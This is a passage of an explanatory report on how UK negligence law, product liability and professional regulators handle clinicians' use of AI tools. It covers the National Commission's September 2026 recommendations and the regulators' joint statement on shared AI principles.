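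Breach is harder. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have supported what they did. Since the later *Bolitho* case, that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. Doctors who accepted the software's doses because everyone in their practice did would have a poor defence if nobody could explain why that was safe.

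The taskforce expects courts to hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done and to take existing regulatory guidelines into account. The regulators' texts on AI could therefore affect negligence claims as well as tribunal decisions.

According to Clyde & Co, a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output properly, risks a finding of negligence. Hughes-Williams and Brain add that choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test the system could also lead to such a finding. Most of this sounds reasonable for a hospital buying software, but it is a lot to ask of a GP who joined a practice last week and found the warfarin software already installed. The negligence test allows for that, because the taskforce thinks reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation.

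NHS Resolution advises clinicians to check an AI result before acting on it, "as with any other test". The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't specify how much to check. When a potassium result arrives, a GP doesn't repeat the laboratory's work but does ask whether the result fits the patient. Asking the same question about the warfarin dose would probably have made the GP pause.

A professional could also be negligent for *not* using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, for no logical reason, declines to use a system that is effective at finding tumours. A court might criticise that radiologist. Few professionals seem likely to be found negligent this way soon, because many hospitals don't have such a system and a responsible body of radiologists still works without one. A tool that does better on average can also be wrong about a particular patient, so a radiologist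 who disagreed with it for a good reason would not be negligent merely because the tool turned out to be right.

Finally, the patient has to prove causation, meaning that the breach probably caused the harm. In the warfarin case, her lawyers would need to show that she probably wouldn't have bled on a suitable dose. Hospital tests showed that her blood was clotting far too slowly, which would help their case.

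Linking carelessness to harm is more difficult in the Medical Protection Society's other case, which closely resembles the missed cancer described earlier. A radiologist is reassured because the software highlighted nothing, and reports a man's chest X-ray as showing no significant abnormality. Six months later, the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. Even if the radiologist was careless, the court has to ask what an earlier scan would have changed. If the cancer had already spread by the time of the first X-ray, earlier treatment might have spared him some suffering without saving his life, and the compensation would reflect that.

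Courts sometimes accept a claim if carelessness made a material contribution to the damage, even when it was one of several causes. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach can't apply to harm from AI. In practice, though, a patient who claims that a doctor misused a chatbot may have to show what proper use would have produced, and Clyde & Co warn that this could be hard to replicate. The supplier might also have replaced the model by the time the case reaches court. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of a tool they were using and when.

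Clyde & Co suggest that clinicians who use chatbots should record why they chose the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. These notes would be excellent evidence, but writing them would take up much of the time the chatbot saved, so many clinicians will probably do it only for difficult decisions.

### When the clinician was careful and the software was wrong

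If the radiologist examined the X-ray properly and the tumour was so faint that many good radiologists would have missed it, there was no breach of duty. The claim against the radiologist then fails, even though the software should have marked the tumour and didn't. The patient might instead seek compensation from the company that made the software.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof that anyone was careless. But the Act was written for physical goods, and software on its own doesn't clearly meet its definition of a product. Clyde & Co think that X-ray equipment with AI built in might count, while a chatbot might not. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the AI inside a machine or as a separate program. The warfarin software probably wouldn't count as a product, so the patient couldn't claim under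 the Act.

She could still try to prove that the developer was negligent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. The warfarin software only made a recommendation, and the GP made the decision. Regulators want a human in charge because it should make care safer, but it may also make the developer harder to sue. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

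NHS Resolution thinks claims are "far more likely" to be against the NHS organisation than the developer. The organisation can then try to recover the money through its contract with the supplier, or under legislation that lets one party responsible for harm seek a contribution from another. A large trust can negotiate a contract with that in mind, but a small private clinic that clicked "accept" on a supplier's standard terms may have very little to rely on.

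The Medical Protection Society expects the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, under post-Brexit arrangements. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, and lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. A patient in Belfast harmed by an AI tool could then have a claim against its maker that a patient in Birmingham would not have. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, including for digital products, and planned to consult in the second half of 2026.

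### Who should take the blame

Legal responsibility for harm therefore falls mostly on clinicians and the organisations they work for. Many people think this is right for clinicians, on the view that whoever signs a decision answers for it, just as professionals have always answered for dictated notes that somebody else typed. The taskforce applies the same reasoning to barristers. A barrister who submits cases invented by an AI system to a court without checking them has breached their duty and may be in contempt of court.

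This rule makes sense because it gives the patient an identifiable person who must explain the decision. It also puts responsibility on somebody who can still prevent the harm and who may know things the software doesn't, like the GP who had heard about the vomiting. If clinicians could blame the software whenever it was wrong, they would have less reason to check it.

The opposing argument uses the idea of a moral crumple zone, which Smith and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The GP's name is on the prescription, but the GP did not design or test the warfarin software and may have had no say in whether the practice used it.

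Smith and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which professionals are required or encouraged by their employer to use AI, have little power to challenge it, and keep all the responsibility. An example from the workshop is "drift", when a tool becomes less accurate because medicine or the patients have changed since it was trained. One attendee thought it unfair to hold an individual professional responsible for this. That seems right, since a GP who sees a few warfarin patients a week has no way to detect a slow decline across thousands of doses.

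Professional regulation may itself push blame towards individuals. One attendee, discussing the phone system that couldn't understand Angus's accent, said that a regulator probably couldn't take up the fault with the developer, so it would focus on the organisation or the people using the system. The GMC can't investigate a software company, so the doctor may be the only person in a case it has power over.

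Defenders of the traditional rule can reply that doctors have never designed their own drugs or scanners, and that the law already deals with cases where these are faulty. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a doctor who relied sensibly on a faulty scanner is not negligent. Fitness to practise decisions also take account of pressure at work. A doctor in a moral crumple zone should therefore have a defence, provided they did what a competent colleague would have done in the same conditions.

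Nobody yet agrees on what that is. Experiments on automation bias suggest that checking an AI recommendation is harder than it looks, but a panel that knows the patient bled will find it easy to say that the GP should have questioned the dose. Even doctors who are cleared go through a long and stressful process. Medical Brief reports an American study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly identified. Their views of the radiologist's liability depended on how AI was integrated into the workflow. Judges decide clinical negligence claims in England without a jury, so the result may not apply to those claims, but tribunal panels include lay people and might react similarly.

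The Medical Protection Society sides largely with the critics. It fears that doctors will become a "liability sink", and argues that they could face a claim for rejecting good advice from AI or for accepting bad advice. It wants the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that a patient could claim against the developer without proving negligence. In both of the hypothetical cases it describes, it thinks the doctor should still be liable but share that liability with the developer.

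The bind is real but somewhat overstated. Under *Bolam*, two doctors can make opposite decisions about the same recommendation without either being negligent, as long as responsible colleagues would support each decision. The society also has a financial interest in its proposal, because it helps members with claims that developers would then share. Still, the proposal would help patients who were harmed by inadequate software despite having a careful doctor, and who may now get no compensation. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to the NHS through higher prices.

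It would be easier to change the tools. A 2025 white paper, supported by the society and written with researchers at the University of York and in Bradford, recommended that AI give clinicians information rather than recommendations until the law changes. The warfarin software might display the trend in the patient's blood results and a question about recent illness, leaving the GP to choose the dose. That would make it harder for the GP to accept a bad answer without thinking, but it would also lose some of the benefit when the software would have chosen a better dose than the GP.

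Other professional bodies, such as the Royal College of Radiologists, also want accountability to cover the whole system. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the taskforce's statement, but Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that some areas of uncertainty still need the government's attention. The Department of Health and Social Care said it would review the Medical Protection Society's recommendations, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The National Commission was already considering the same problem and made proposals on accountability in September.

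## 10 September 2026: the National Commission's report

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, a week before the regulators' joint statement. The MHRA had launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 as an independent advisory group. It had no legal powers, so its proposals would take effect only if the government, the MHRA and others adopted them. The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

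Much of the report is about medical devices. But the Commission also wanted makers, healthcare providers and clinicians to share responsibility for AI, so several recommendations affect the professionals who use it.

### Who led the Commission and whom it consulted

Two practising NHS doctors led the Commission. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, was the chair, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was his deputy. The other members included experts from the United States and Singapore.

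The Commission's remit covered accountability, transparency, clinical practice and the way organisations manage AI, as well as devices, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) noted that it included legal liability. The Commission was also meant to attract investment and to help the government put the NHS ahead of every other health system in its use of AI. These aims can conflict with caution, since a tool that reaches patients sooner usually has less evidence to support it.

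The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people in a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) adds that 117 clinicians and representatives took part in roundtables and 78 members of the public joined workshops. These groups total fewer than 1,000, so most of the 12,000 must have contributed in some other way, presumably through surveys.

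In the call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People chose whether to respond, and those content with the rules may have been less likely to.

The public workshops give a better idea of what people think after they have had time to discuss the subject. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, ran them with the polling company Ipsos in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Participants cared most about accuracy. They also saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI, and did not want AI to result in worse care for any group. None of the workshops was held in Scotland or Northern Ireland, although the Commission drew on evidence from all four nations elsewhere in its work.

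In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes wrote that people had debated how the health service should use AI, not whether it should. Patients and carers consistently stressed human oversight. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that a human check is a weaker safeguard than many patients may assume, so the Commission had good reason not to rely on it alone.

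### Regulation by risk, over a product's whole life and across the health system

The Commission concluded that regulation should be more proportionate to risk, continue throughout a product's life and involve the whole health system. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it reached this view because the current rules mostly suit products that stay the same after they go on sale. AI products may change quickly, and they depend on the data, staff and working methods of each hospital, so a single assessment before sale can't show how well they will work everywhere.

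For a hospital that wants to try a new version of the chest X-ray software, the proposed system might work like this:

1. The MHRA gives the maker a limited authorisation, which the Commission compared to a learner driver's L-plates. The software goes first to hospitals that can show they are ready to use AI safely.
2. The hospital uses it under close supervision while the maker gathers evidence from real patients. If the software performs well, the MHRA authorises it more fully.
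3. The MHRA and the maker settle in advance how the maker will manage certain changes, so that it can keep the software up to date.
4. Monitoring continues for as long as hospitals use the software. If the maker breaks the law, the MHRA can fine it.

In a hospital trial, radiologists would presumably share the role of a learner driver's supervisor, checking the software before anyone knew how well it worked there. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, so the hospital would also need to compare the software's results with patients' later diagnoses. Otherwise the trial could make a poor tool look better than it was.

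The Commission was also concerned about Class I, the lowest risk class for medical devices. Many makers of AI software put their own products in this class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. The Commission thought some of these products might need more scrutiny before use. The PSA's workshop report suggested requiring professionals to make sure a tool is approved for the task. But if the maker chose the class and registered the product itself, a GP could learn very little from the registration about whether the tool was safe.

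### Competence, training and independent judgement

The Commission expects clinicians to become competent in any technology that forms part of their role, as they do with other innovations in health care. It also wants them to remain able to use their own judgement and challenge an AI tool's output. In return, they should have guidance, education and a clear route for raising concerns. This account comes from *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026) in Fitness to Practise News, a publication of the barristers' chambers Kings View.

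The GMC already expects doctors to work within their competence when they use AI, so the duty to be competent is largely familiar to them. The promised support could change more, because very few doctors in the Royal College of Physicians survey had access to training in clinical AI tools.

The Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care and the other health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox for healthcare providers, with versions suited to particular medical products. A hospital could use the toolbox to judge whether it was ready for an AI tool, then put the necessary controls and management in place. Providers would share the methods they used and, in return, could consult a collection of other providers' emerging practice.

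A small GP practice could then copy checks that a large hospital trust had already tried. The collection could be particularly useful if it recorded how long staff spent checking AI-written notes and how many errors they caught. Regulators have little such evidence from ordinary clinics, which is one reason their guidance doesn't say how much checking is enough.

Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. The toolbox could help a hospital identify what it lacks, but it would still have to find the staff and money. The Royal College of Radiologists promised to support training for all doctors through a national lecture series. This may help, though the trained doctors in the Pakistan trial still followed wrong advice.

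Better information about individual tools might help a clinician's judgement more than a general instruction to stay alert. The Commission recommended designing devices to suit their users and giving those users greater transparency. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired its technology working group, said that honesty about a system's uncertainties would help clinicians judge when to question it. For example, a radiologist warned that the software often misses tumours partly hidden behind the heart could check that area more carefully.

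### Sharing responsibility between maker, provider and clinician

At a meeting on 20 November 2025, the Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in health care, as the Professional Standards Authority noted in its evidence. The Commission's answer was a "shared-responsibility model", in which makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities.

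The Commission's proposals rely heavily on sales contracts between manufacturers and providers, which should set out how each party will control the risks and meet the regulations. The Commission wanted to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without enough support.

In the case of the GP who followed software's advice to increase a patient's warfarin dose, a good contract might require the supplier to say whether the software took account of recent illness, and the practice to train its doctors in what to enter. The GP would have a stronger defence if the supplier had never given that information or the practice had never passed it on. The contract would also help the practice recover money from the supplier.

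Such a contract would not settle everything, because neither the patient nor the GMC would be a party to it. The GMC could still ask why the GP had ignored the diarrhoea and vomiting. A small practice may also have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. When a doctor uses a personal chatbot account, there is no contract between supplier and employer, so the recommendation would not help the many clinicians who choose their own tools.

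The Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK to work on redress for patients whose care falls below what they could reasonably expect. That standard sounds close to the existing test for negligence. Read literally, it may not help a patient whose cancer was missed because of faulty software, despite a careful doctor. The present law handles this case worst.

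Medical Protection made a similar criticism. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Townley welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" and agreed that professionals should not have to answer for risks they can't realistically manage.

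In the National Commission's defence, the Law Commission was already reviewing that law. The law also covers all kinds of consumer products, so a group of healthcare experts was not well placed to redesign it. Still, liability was within the National Commission's scope, and it could have asked the Law Commission to prioritise medical software. Unless the law changes, the shared-responsibility model depends heavily on what suppliers agree to in their contracts.

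### Telling patients about AI

Patients told the Commission that they wanted to know when AI is used in their care. The MHRA says the Commission responded with a "new expectation to be informed" and a proportionate way of keeping patients informed as the NHS uses more AI.

This is weaker than a requirement for consent, and closer to NHS England's current advice on AI scribes than to the earlier advice that consent must be explicit. "Proportionate" probably also means that staff need not mention every use. For example, a hospital might put up a notice about software that arranges appointments, while a doctor explains in person that AI helped to choose a treatment.

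This might satisfy the attendees at the PSA workshop who expected AI to become too ordinary to mention, but perhaps not those who worried about patients detained under the Mental Health Act, because telling patients about a tool doesn't give them any power to refuse it.

The Commission also wanted the public to be able to search for safety information about specific AI devices, including adverse incidents. It suggested building on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine. Patients would need to know a product's name to search for it, so it would become more important for clinicians to tell them which AI product was used.

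Such records would need careful explanation, because a tool that thousands of clinicians use may have more reported incidents than a worse tool that hardly anyone uses. A professional would need to understand this and might have to explain it to an anxious patient.

### Reporting problems

The Commission recommended improving the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme and reporting more regularly on how AI devices perform. It also called for clearer safety warnings for patients and professionals, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and new risks.

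Regular performance reports could reveal drift, which individual clinicians can hardly detect alone. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said the company's monitoring in the NHS had found that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Newton's Tree would benefit commercially from more monitoring, but his claim is plausible because patients and working methods also change.

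Many AI scribes may fall outside these arrangements. According to HTN, the MHRA's recent guidance confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices under the current rules if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advised users of these products to consider carefully how to use them safely. These scribes therefore fall outside device regulation partly because a clinician reviews their output, but a GP who is running late may only skim the notes.

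Suppliers can monitor their scribes voluntarily. Accurx, which makes one, says that it audits a random sample of notes every month and uses any problems it finds to improve the product. Regular audits are sensible, but they would be more convincing if someone independent carried them out or the company published the results.

The Commission wanted a clearer definition of a medical device. This could bring more AI tools under MHRA regulation, or at least help professionals see which ones the MHRA does not regulate.

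### What the professional bodies asked for

In February 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists, the Society of Radiographers and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine issued a joint statement alongside their evidence. The three bodies represent people who work with medical imaging and radiotherapy, including, in the Institute's case, the scientists and engineers who look after much of the equipment. Their members already used and tested AI every day, so they had more practical experience of it than most of the other professions.

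The Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution* sets out three priorities: checks throughout a tool's life, enough trained staff to use it safely, and clear accountability across the whole system. The College argued that staffing was a matter of patient safety and belonged in regulation. Radiologists need time to look at scans properly, and hospitals need people who can tell when their software has begun to perform worse.

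In its evidence, the PSA instead asked the Commission to deal with risks from AI that is not a medical device, and suggested that the UK's Law Commissions run a joint project on liability. It also wanted professional regulators to help monitor AI devices after sale, so that clinicians' actual use of a tool would be considered alongside the manufacturer's data.

The table compares the main requests with the recommendations as the MHRA and HTN summarise them.

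| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology bodies | Evidence before sale, openness about a tool's limitations, and compulsory monitoring afterwards | Largely met, through staged authorisation, continuous monitoring and more transparency for users |
| Radiology bodies | National workforce planning, funded training, recognised roles and protected time | Partly met, through the readiness toolbox; neither summary mentions funding or protected time |
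| Radiology bodies | Clear responsibilities for makers, organisations and professionals, including liability | Met in principle by the shared-responsibility model, but liability law stays the same |
| PSA | Action on risks from AI that is not a medical device | Partly met, through a clearer definition of a device |
| PSA | A joint Law Commissions project on liability | Neither summary mentions it; the health department would convene work on redress instead |
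| PSA | A part for professional regulators in monitoring devices | Neither summary mentions a specific part for them |
| PSA | No-fault reporting for professionals who have used AI properly | Neither summary mentions it |

The radiology bodies got more of what they asked for on monitoring than on anything else. The college's president, Stephen Harden, singled out monitoring for praise and thought it would give doctors the confidence to use AI. The workforce request matters just as much for radiologists, because even a well-monitored tool is risky if nobody has time to check its results.

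No-fault reporting would also have supported the Commission's own plans. Better reporting forms are of limited use if a nurse believes that filling one in could lead to an NMC investigation. Only the professional regulators, not the MHRA, could promise not to investigate, so it is a natural subject for them to address together.

In *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the Professional Record Standards Body, which develops standards for health and care records, called for "guard rails" and a review of AI output before it is saved to the record. It also proposed an "Accelerator" to bring clinicians and industry together to write guidance and help professional bodies endorse it. The IBMS (2026), which represents biomedical scientists, wanted the Commission to listen to laboratory staff. The Royal College of Pharmacy said the recommendations aligned closely with the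 principles it had put forward, including meaningful human oversight and clear accountability.

### The PSA's response and the question of common guidance

The PSA had told the Commission that the regulation of AI in health care needed significant reform. It rated the current framework as "somewhat loose" and thought existing liability law was unfit for AI. It repeated its 2023 call for discussions about regulating AI to include professional regulation. It said that clinicians needed clearer and more consistent expectations, and that regulators should be able to set out the boundaries of a professional's responsibility.

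Neither the MHRA nor HTN mentions a request for professional regulators to write common guidance. The shared-responsibility model gives regulators in general a role, and clinicians are supposed to receive guidance, but each regulator could provide its own. Fitness to Practise News said the report raised questions about how regulators should apply their existing standards. It suggested that they might need to weigh a professional's accountability against the organisation's responsibilities and the technology's safeguards.

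The PSA welcomed the report on the day it came out. Its chair, Caroline Corby, said that professionals "need clarity about what is expected of them" and that patients need to understand more about how AI is being used. She said the PSA would consider how to build on its work with the regulators and Accredited Registers to help put the recommendations into practice.

Melanie Venables, director of policy and communications at the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), said that public and professional confidence in AI depended partly on consistent expectations about its use. She also argued in the PSA's statement that working together would allow a "preventative approach" to regulation. Complaints about clinicians' use of AI were still rare, so regulators could agree on what they expected before many cases reached a tribunal.

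## 17 September 2026: the joint statement of intent

Only five of the ten statutory regulators signed the education statement in February. All ten, including the GMC and the NMC, joined the September statement, so the new principles should cover doctors and nurses too.

The signatories' promise is about the professionals who use AI, which is narrower than some of the headlines implied. PSA (2026) announced a statement "on the regulation of AI in healthcare", but none of the signatories decides whether an AI product may be sold.

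### Who signed and who did not

The PSA's headline gave the number of regulators and registers, besides the PSA itself, as 38. That is every body the PSA oversees, as Healthcare Management's *Single set of health and social care standards to strengthen public protection* also gives totals of ten regulators and 28 registers. But according to ICT&health, the registers joined through an alliance that represents them. This is presumably the Accredited Registers Collaborative, which the PSA had mentioned a week earlier as a partner in its work on AI.

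It is unclear whether the organisations that run the 28 registers each approved the statement separately. Any that had little influence over the principles may be slow to add them to their own codes.

No patients' organisation, trade union or employer is among the signatories. By contrast, GOsC's *Sector-wide consent principles launched to enhance patient safety* describes shared principles on consent from a working group whose leaders included the HCPC, the Patients Association and the Patient Safety Commissioner. The signatories of the AI statement could still involve such groups when they start drafting, and would have good reason to, since patients and professionals are likely to disagree about when to ask permission to use AI.

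### The promise, the hopes and the gaps

The signatories promise to jointly develop high-level principles to support the safe, effective and ethical use of AI by health and care professionals. According to the PSA's summary, the principles are also meant to protect patients and support public confidence.

The PSA thinks AI could support professionals, improve outcomes and make services more efficient. It also names five risks: inaccurate information, bias, loss of privacy, overreliance on technology and the erosion of professional judgement.

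Overreliance and eroded judgement are problems in the user as much as in the product, and they are probably the hardest to write a principle about. A pharmacist can find out where a tool stores its data, but the experiments on automation bias suggest it is much harder to notice when they have begun to trust the tool too much. A principle on eroded judgement might ask professionals to do some of their work without AI, to keep in practice. That would be a significant change from the regulators' existing advice, which is mostly about understanding tools and checking their output.

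The signatories do not appear to have published a deadline for the principles, named a body to draft them or promised a public consultation. The PSA's Regulatory Data and AI Group, where the regulators and registers already meet, would be an obvious choice to draft them.

The lack of a date for the shared principles is awkward because several regulators are already rewriting their own texts. The NMC had planned to consult on its new code that same month, the HCPC had promised information on AI for the autumn, and the GDC was replacing its standards. If the principles arrive after those texts are final, the regulators will have to reopen any that conflict with them.

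The signatories also have to decide what counts as AI, and a broader definition will require more general principles. The GPhC already defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers AI scribes and chest X-ray software, and probably the dental clinic's phone system from the PSA workshop.

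A larger gap is that the statement does not set out what each signatory must do once the principles exist. A regulator could help write and endorse them, leave its own code and guidance unchanged, and still have kept its promise to develop them. The regulators had gone a step further on racism in May 2026, when they committed to shared principles that already existed. Charlie Massey, the GMC's chief executive, called that collective commitment "powerful" in a GMC statement. The AI principles had not yet been written, so the regulators could commit only to developing them.

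### How the press and the professions responded

The trade press reported the announcement with little criticism but disagreed about what the regulators had promised. The headline of Bone's report for pharmacists referred to "joint guidance". Dentistry's news page *Dental regulation, standards and fitness to practise* lists a story headlined "GDC to develop rules for ethical AI use in healthcare", but the summary below it refers to "high-level principles".

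The difference matters particularly to dentists because the GDC had spent the summer explaining why it wanted fewer rules. In its *Framework for professionalism* (2026), the GDC wrote, "Rules tell you what to do. Principles help you decide what to do." A dentist who read only the headline might expect a list of permitted tools, which is close to the opposite of what the GDC intends.

ICT&health gave the most favourable reading, arguing that the statement moved an important part of the debate from the technology to the responsibilities of the people who use it. A device can meet every product requirement and still leave open how a clinician should use its output and what competence that takes. This argument is right, though the PSA had made much the same complaint to the government in 2023.

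The GOsC announced that it had signed as part of "a shared commitment". Patients' groups appear to have published no response. Patients and service users took part in the February workshop, according to Patient Safety Learning's introduction to a blog post about it, but they discussed a series of scenarios, not a draft of the joint principles.

Some professional bodies had already asked for something similar. In February, the Society of Radiographers called for clear and consistent regulation across developers, healthcare providers and professionals in *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026). The joint statement could meet that request for professionals, but it would do little to help a radiographer whose hospital buys poor software. In September, Dental Protection called on the GDC to write clear guidance on AI, and high-level principles alone are unlikely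 to satisfy that request.

### One set of expectations or one for each profession

The signatories want to avoid professions working under what ICT&health describes as "substantially different expectations". One reason is that professionals rely on each other's work. Suppose a pharmacist and a physiotherapist both use an AI scribe to write in the same patient's record. If the pharmacist has to check every sentence but the physiotherapist may skim, a nurse who reads the record can't tell how far to trust each entry.

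Regulators may also notice more if they work together. In January, PSA (2026) supported a cross-sector "Lab" for AI regulation in its response to a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It argued that sharing what they learn could help regulators deal with systemic problems that each might miss alone. For example, if an AI scribe tends to record examinations that never happened, four regulators might each receive a single complaint and not see a pattern.

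Although the General Osteopathic Council already had its own AI guidance, it had told the MHRA that professional regulators were grappling with very similar issues and that it saw the benefit of shared approaches. Many of the Accredited Registers are presumably in a weaker position, because a small association may have no staff who can write such guidance.

ICT&health described the statement as an attempt to establish consistency before separate rules develop, but some already existed, and there is a reasonable case for them. The GOsC issued its guidance for osteopaths 16 months before the joint statement. If it had waited for 38 other organisations to agree, osteopaths would still have had nothing specific to follow.

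The risks also vary between professions, as a participant quoted on the Professional Standards Authority's page about the workshop pointed out. People who know a profession well are more likely to see where its work goes wrong. Pharmacists' organisations, for instance, have been writing about AI for some time. The Royal College of Pharmacy published a policy in January 2025, which said that employers and others must give pharmacists time to develop AI skills. In August 2026 the Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) published guidance that asks pharmacists to identify where AI is used in their workflow, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*. A committee writing for 38 bodies might not think of that advice, which is useful in a pharmacy because software may check prescriptions in the background.

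Separate texts also let regulators learn from one another's mistakes. If one regulator asks for a check that turns out not to work, the others can avoid it, whereas a bad shared principle would affect every profession.

These arguments don't really exclude each other. The Professional Standards Authority noted in its summary that participants in the February workshop favoured a mix of the two, and the joint statement leaves room for that. Deciding which questions belong at which level is harder.

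### Whether principles for everyone can say enough

Thirty-eight bodies can agree most easily on what all their codes already require. They would all sign a principle that professionals should "use AI responsibly", but it would change nothing. The same could happen with consent. Chiropractors must get consent before using new technology, while osteopaths have more freedom to decide what a tool requires. Both regulators might accept a sentence like "tell patients about AI where appropriate", which would leave the difference between their rules unchanged.

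The consent principles that the HCPC helped to lead give some support to this worry. The GOsC said the principles aligned well with its existing practice standards, which is reassuring about the standards but also suggests that osteopaths did not have to change much.

The GDC's new framework is probably the best argument for broad principles. Its four principles are that the dental team should treat patients with respect, practise safely and effectively, maintain trust in the profession and work in partnership with others. They are meant to give dentists room to use their judgement in situations that no rule covers. AI creates many such situations, and a rule about a particular chatbot could be out of date within months.

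The GDC supports its four principles with expectations and guidance, and it tested whether the framework would fit its fitness to practise process (GDC, 2026). In its response to the GDC, the PSA asked for clearer expectations alongside the principles. So those who defend principles in dentistry assume that someone will also write the expectations and guidance, but the signatories of the joint statement have promised to develop only the principles together.

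In 2023 the Professional Standards Authority worried that the government's principles-based approach might rely too much on many bodies being able to adapt. The same objection now applies to the Authority's own project. If each of 38 bodies has to interpret the principles itself, those with few staff may not do it, and the others may reach different conclusions.

Dentists also have reason to care how specific a principle is. Another item on Dentistry's page reports that only 38% of registrants whose fitness to practise cases had ended trusted the process to get the result right. A vague principle leaves more of a case to the panel's interpretation, so people who distrust the panel will want more detail.

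A short principle can still be useful, but it has to name something a careless person might fail to do. One example is "Never file an AI-drafted record that you have not read", which doesn't depend on a particular technology. It would apply to both surgeons and social workers, and a panel could fairly easily establish whether someone had broken it.

### An illustration: three professionals and one AI scribe

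The following case is invented, and so is its principle. Suppose the signatories agree on "check what you sign". A woman sees a GP about her low mood, a pharmacist about a sore throat and a counsellor about her marriage. The counsellor is self-employed and belongs to an Accredited Register. All three use the same AI scribe, and each note it writes contains one false sentence:

- The GP's note says that she has no thoughts of self-harm, but the GP never asked.
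- The pharmacist's note says that she has no allergies, although she mentioned that penicillin once gave her a rash.
- The counsellor's note says that her husband controls her money. What she said was that he does the household accounts.

Each of them files the note without reading it.

Under the shared principle, all three professionals were wrong to file the notes unread, and they can't blame the scribe or its supplier. If the woman complained to the GMC, the GPhC and the counsellor's register, all three bodies could start from the same expectation.

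The principle would add most for the GP, because the GMC's advice on AI contains no specific instruction to check output. It would add very little for the pharmacist, because the GPhC's instructions on checking are already more specific and the PDA tells pharmacists to evaluate output critically before acting on it. The pharmacist's lawyer might argue that "check what you sign" is now the agreed standard and is less demanding than the GPhC's instructions. The signatories could prevent this by saying that the principles are a minimum and that stricter guidance still applies.

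Several other questions would need an answer for each profession.

| Question | GP | Pharmacist | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deserves the closest check? | Symptoms, risks and the plan for treatment | Allergies, doses and what the patient was given | Whether the note turns the client's words into an accusation or a diagnosis |
| How much should the note contain? | Enough for the next clinician to continue treatment | Enough to explain the advice or the supply of a medicine | Perhaps very little |
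| Who makes sure the scribe is suitable? | Mostly the practice | The pharmacy owner, under the GPhC's position statement | The counsellor, alone |
| What if the patient dislikes being recorded? | The GP types the note | The pharmacist types the note | The counsellor may need to ask whether recording is right for this client at all |

Even if everyone accepted the same duty to check, checking would take some professionals longer than others. If a GP takes two minutes to compare a note with the transcript of a ten-minute appointment, a counsellor might need ten minutes for a fifty-minute session. With five clients a day, that comes to 50 minutes, the length of another session. Few counsellors would do it, and guidance for them might sensibly suggest writing a short note in their own words instead.

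"Check what you sign" is also a principle about accuracy, but an accurate note can still be a bad one. A GP's record has to be useful to other clinicians, but many counsellors deliberately keep brief notes because clients tell them things they would not want anyone else to read. If a scribe accurately recorded everything the woman said about her husband, the note would pass the check but might still harm her if somebody else obtained it.

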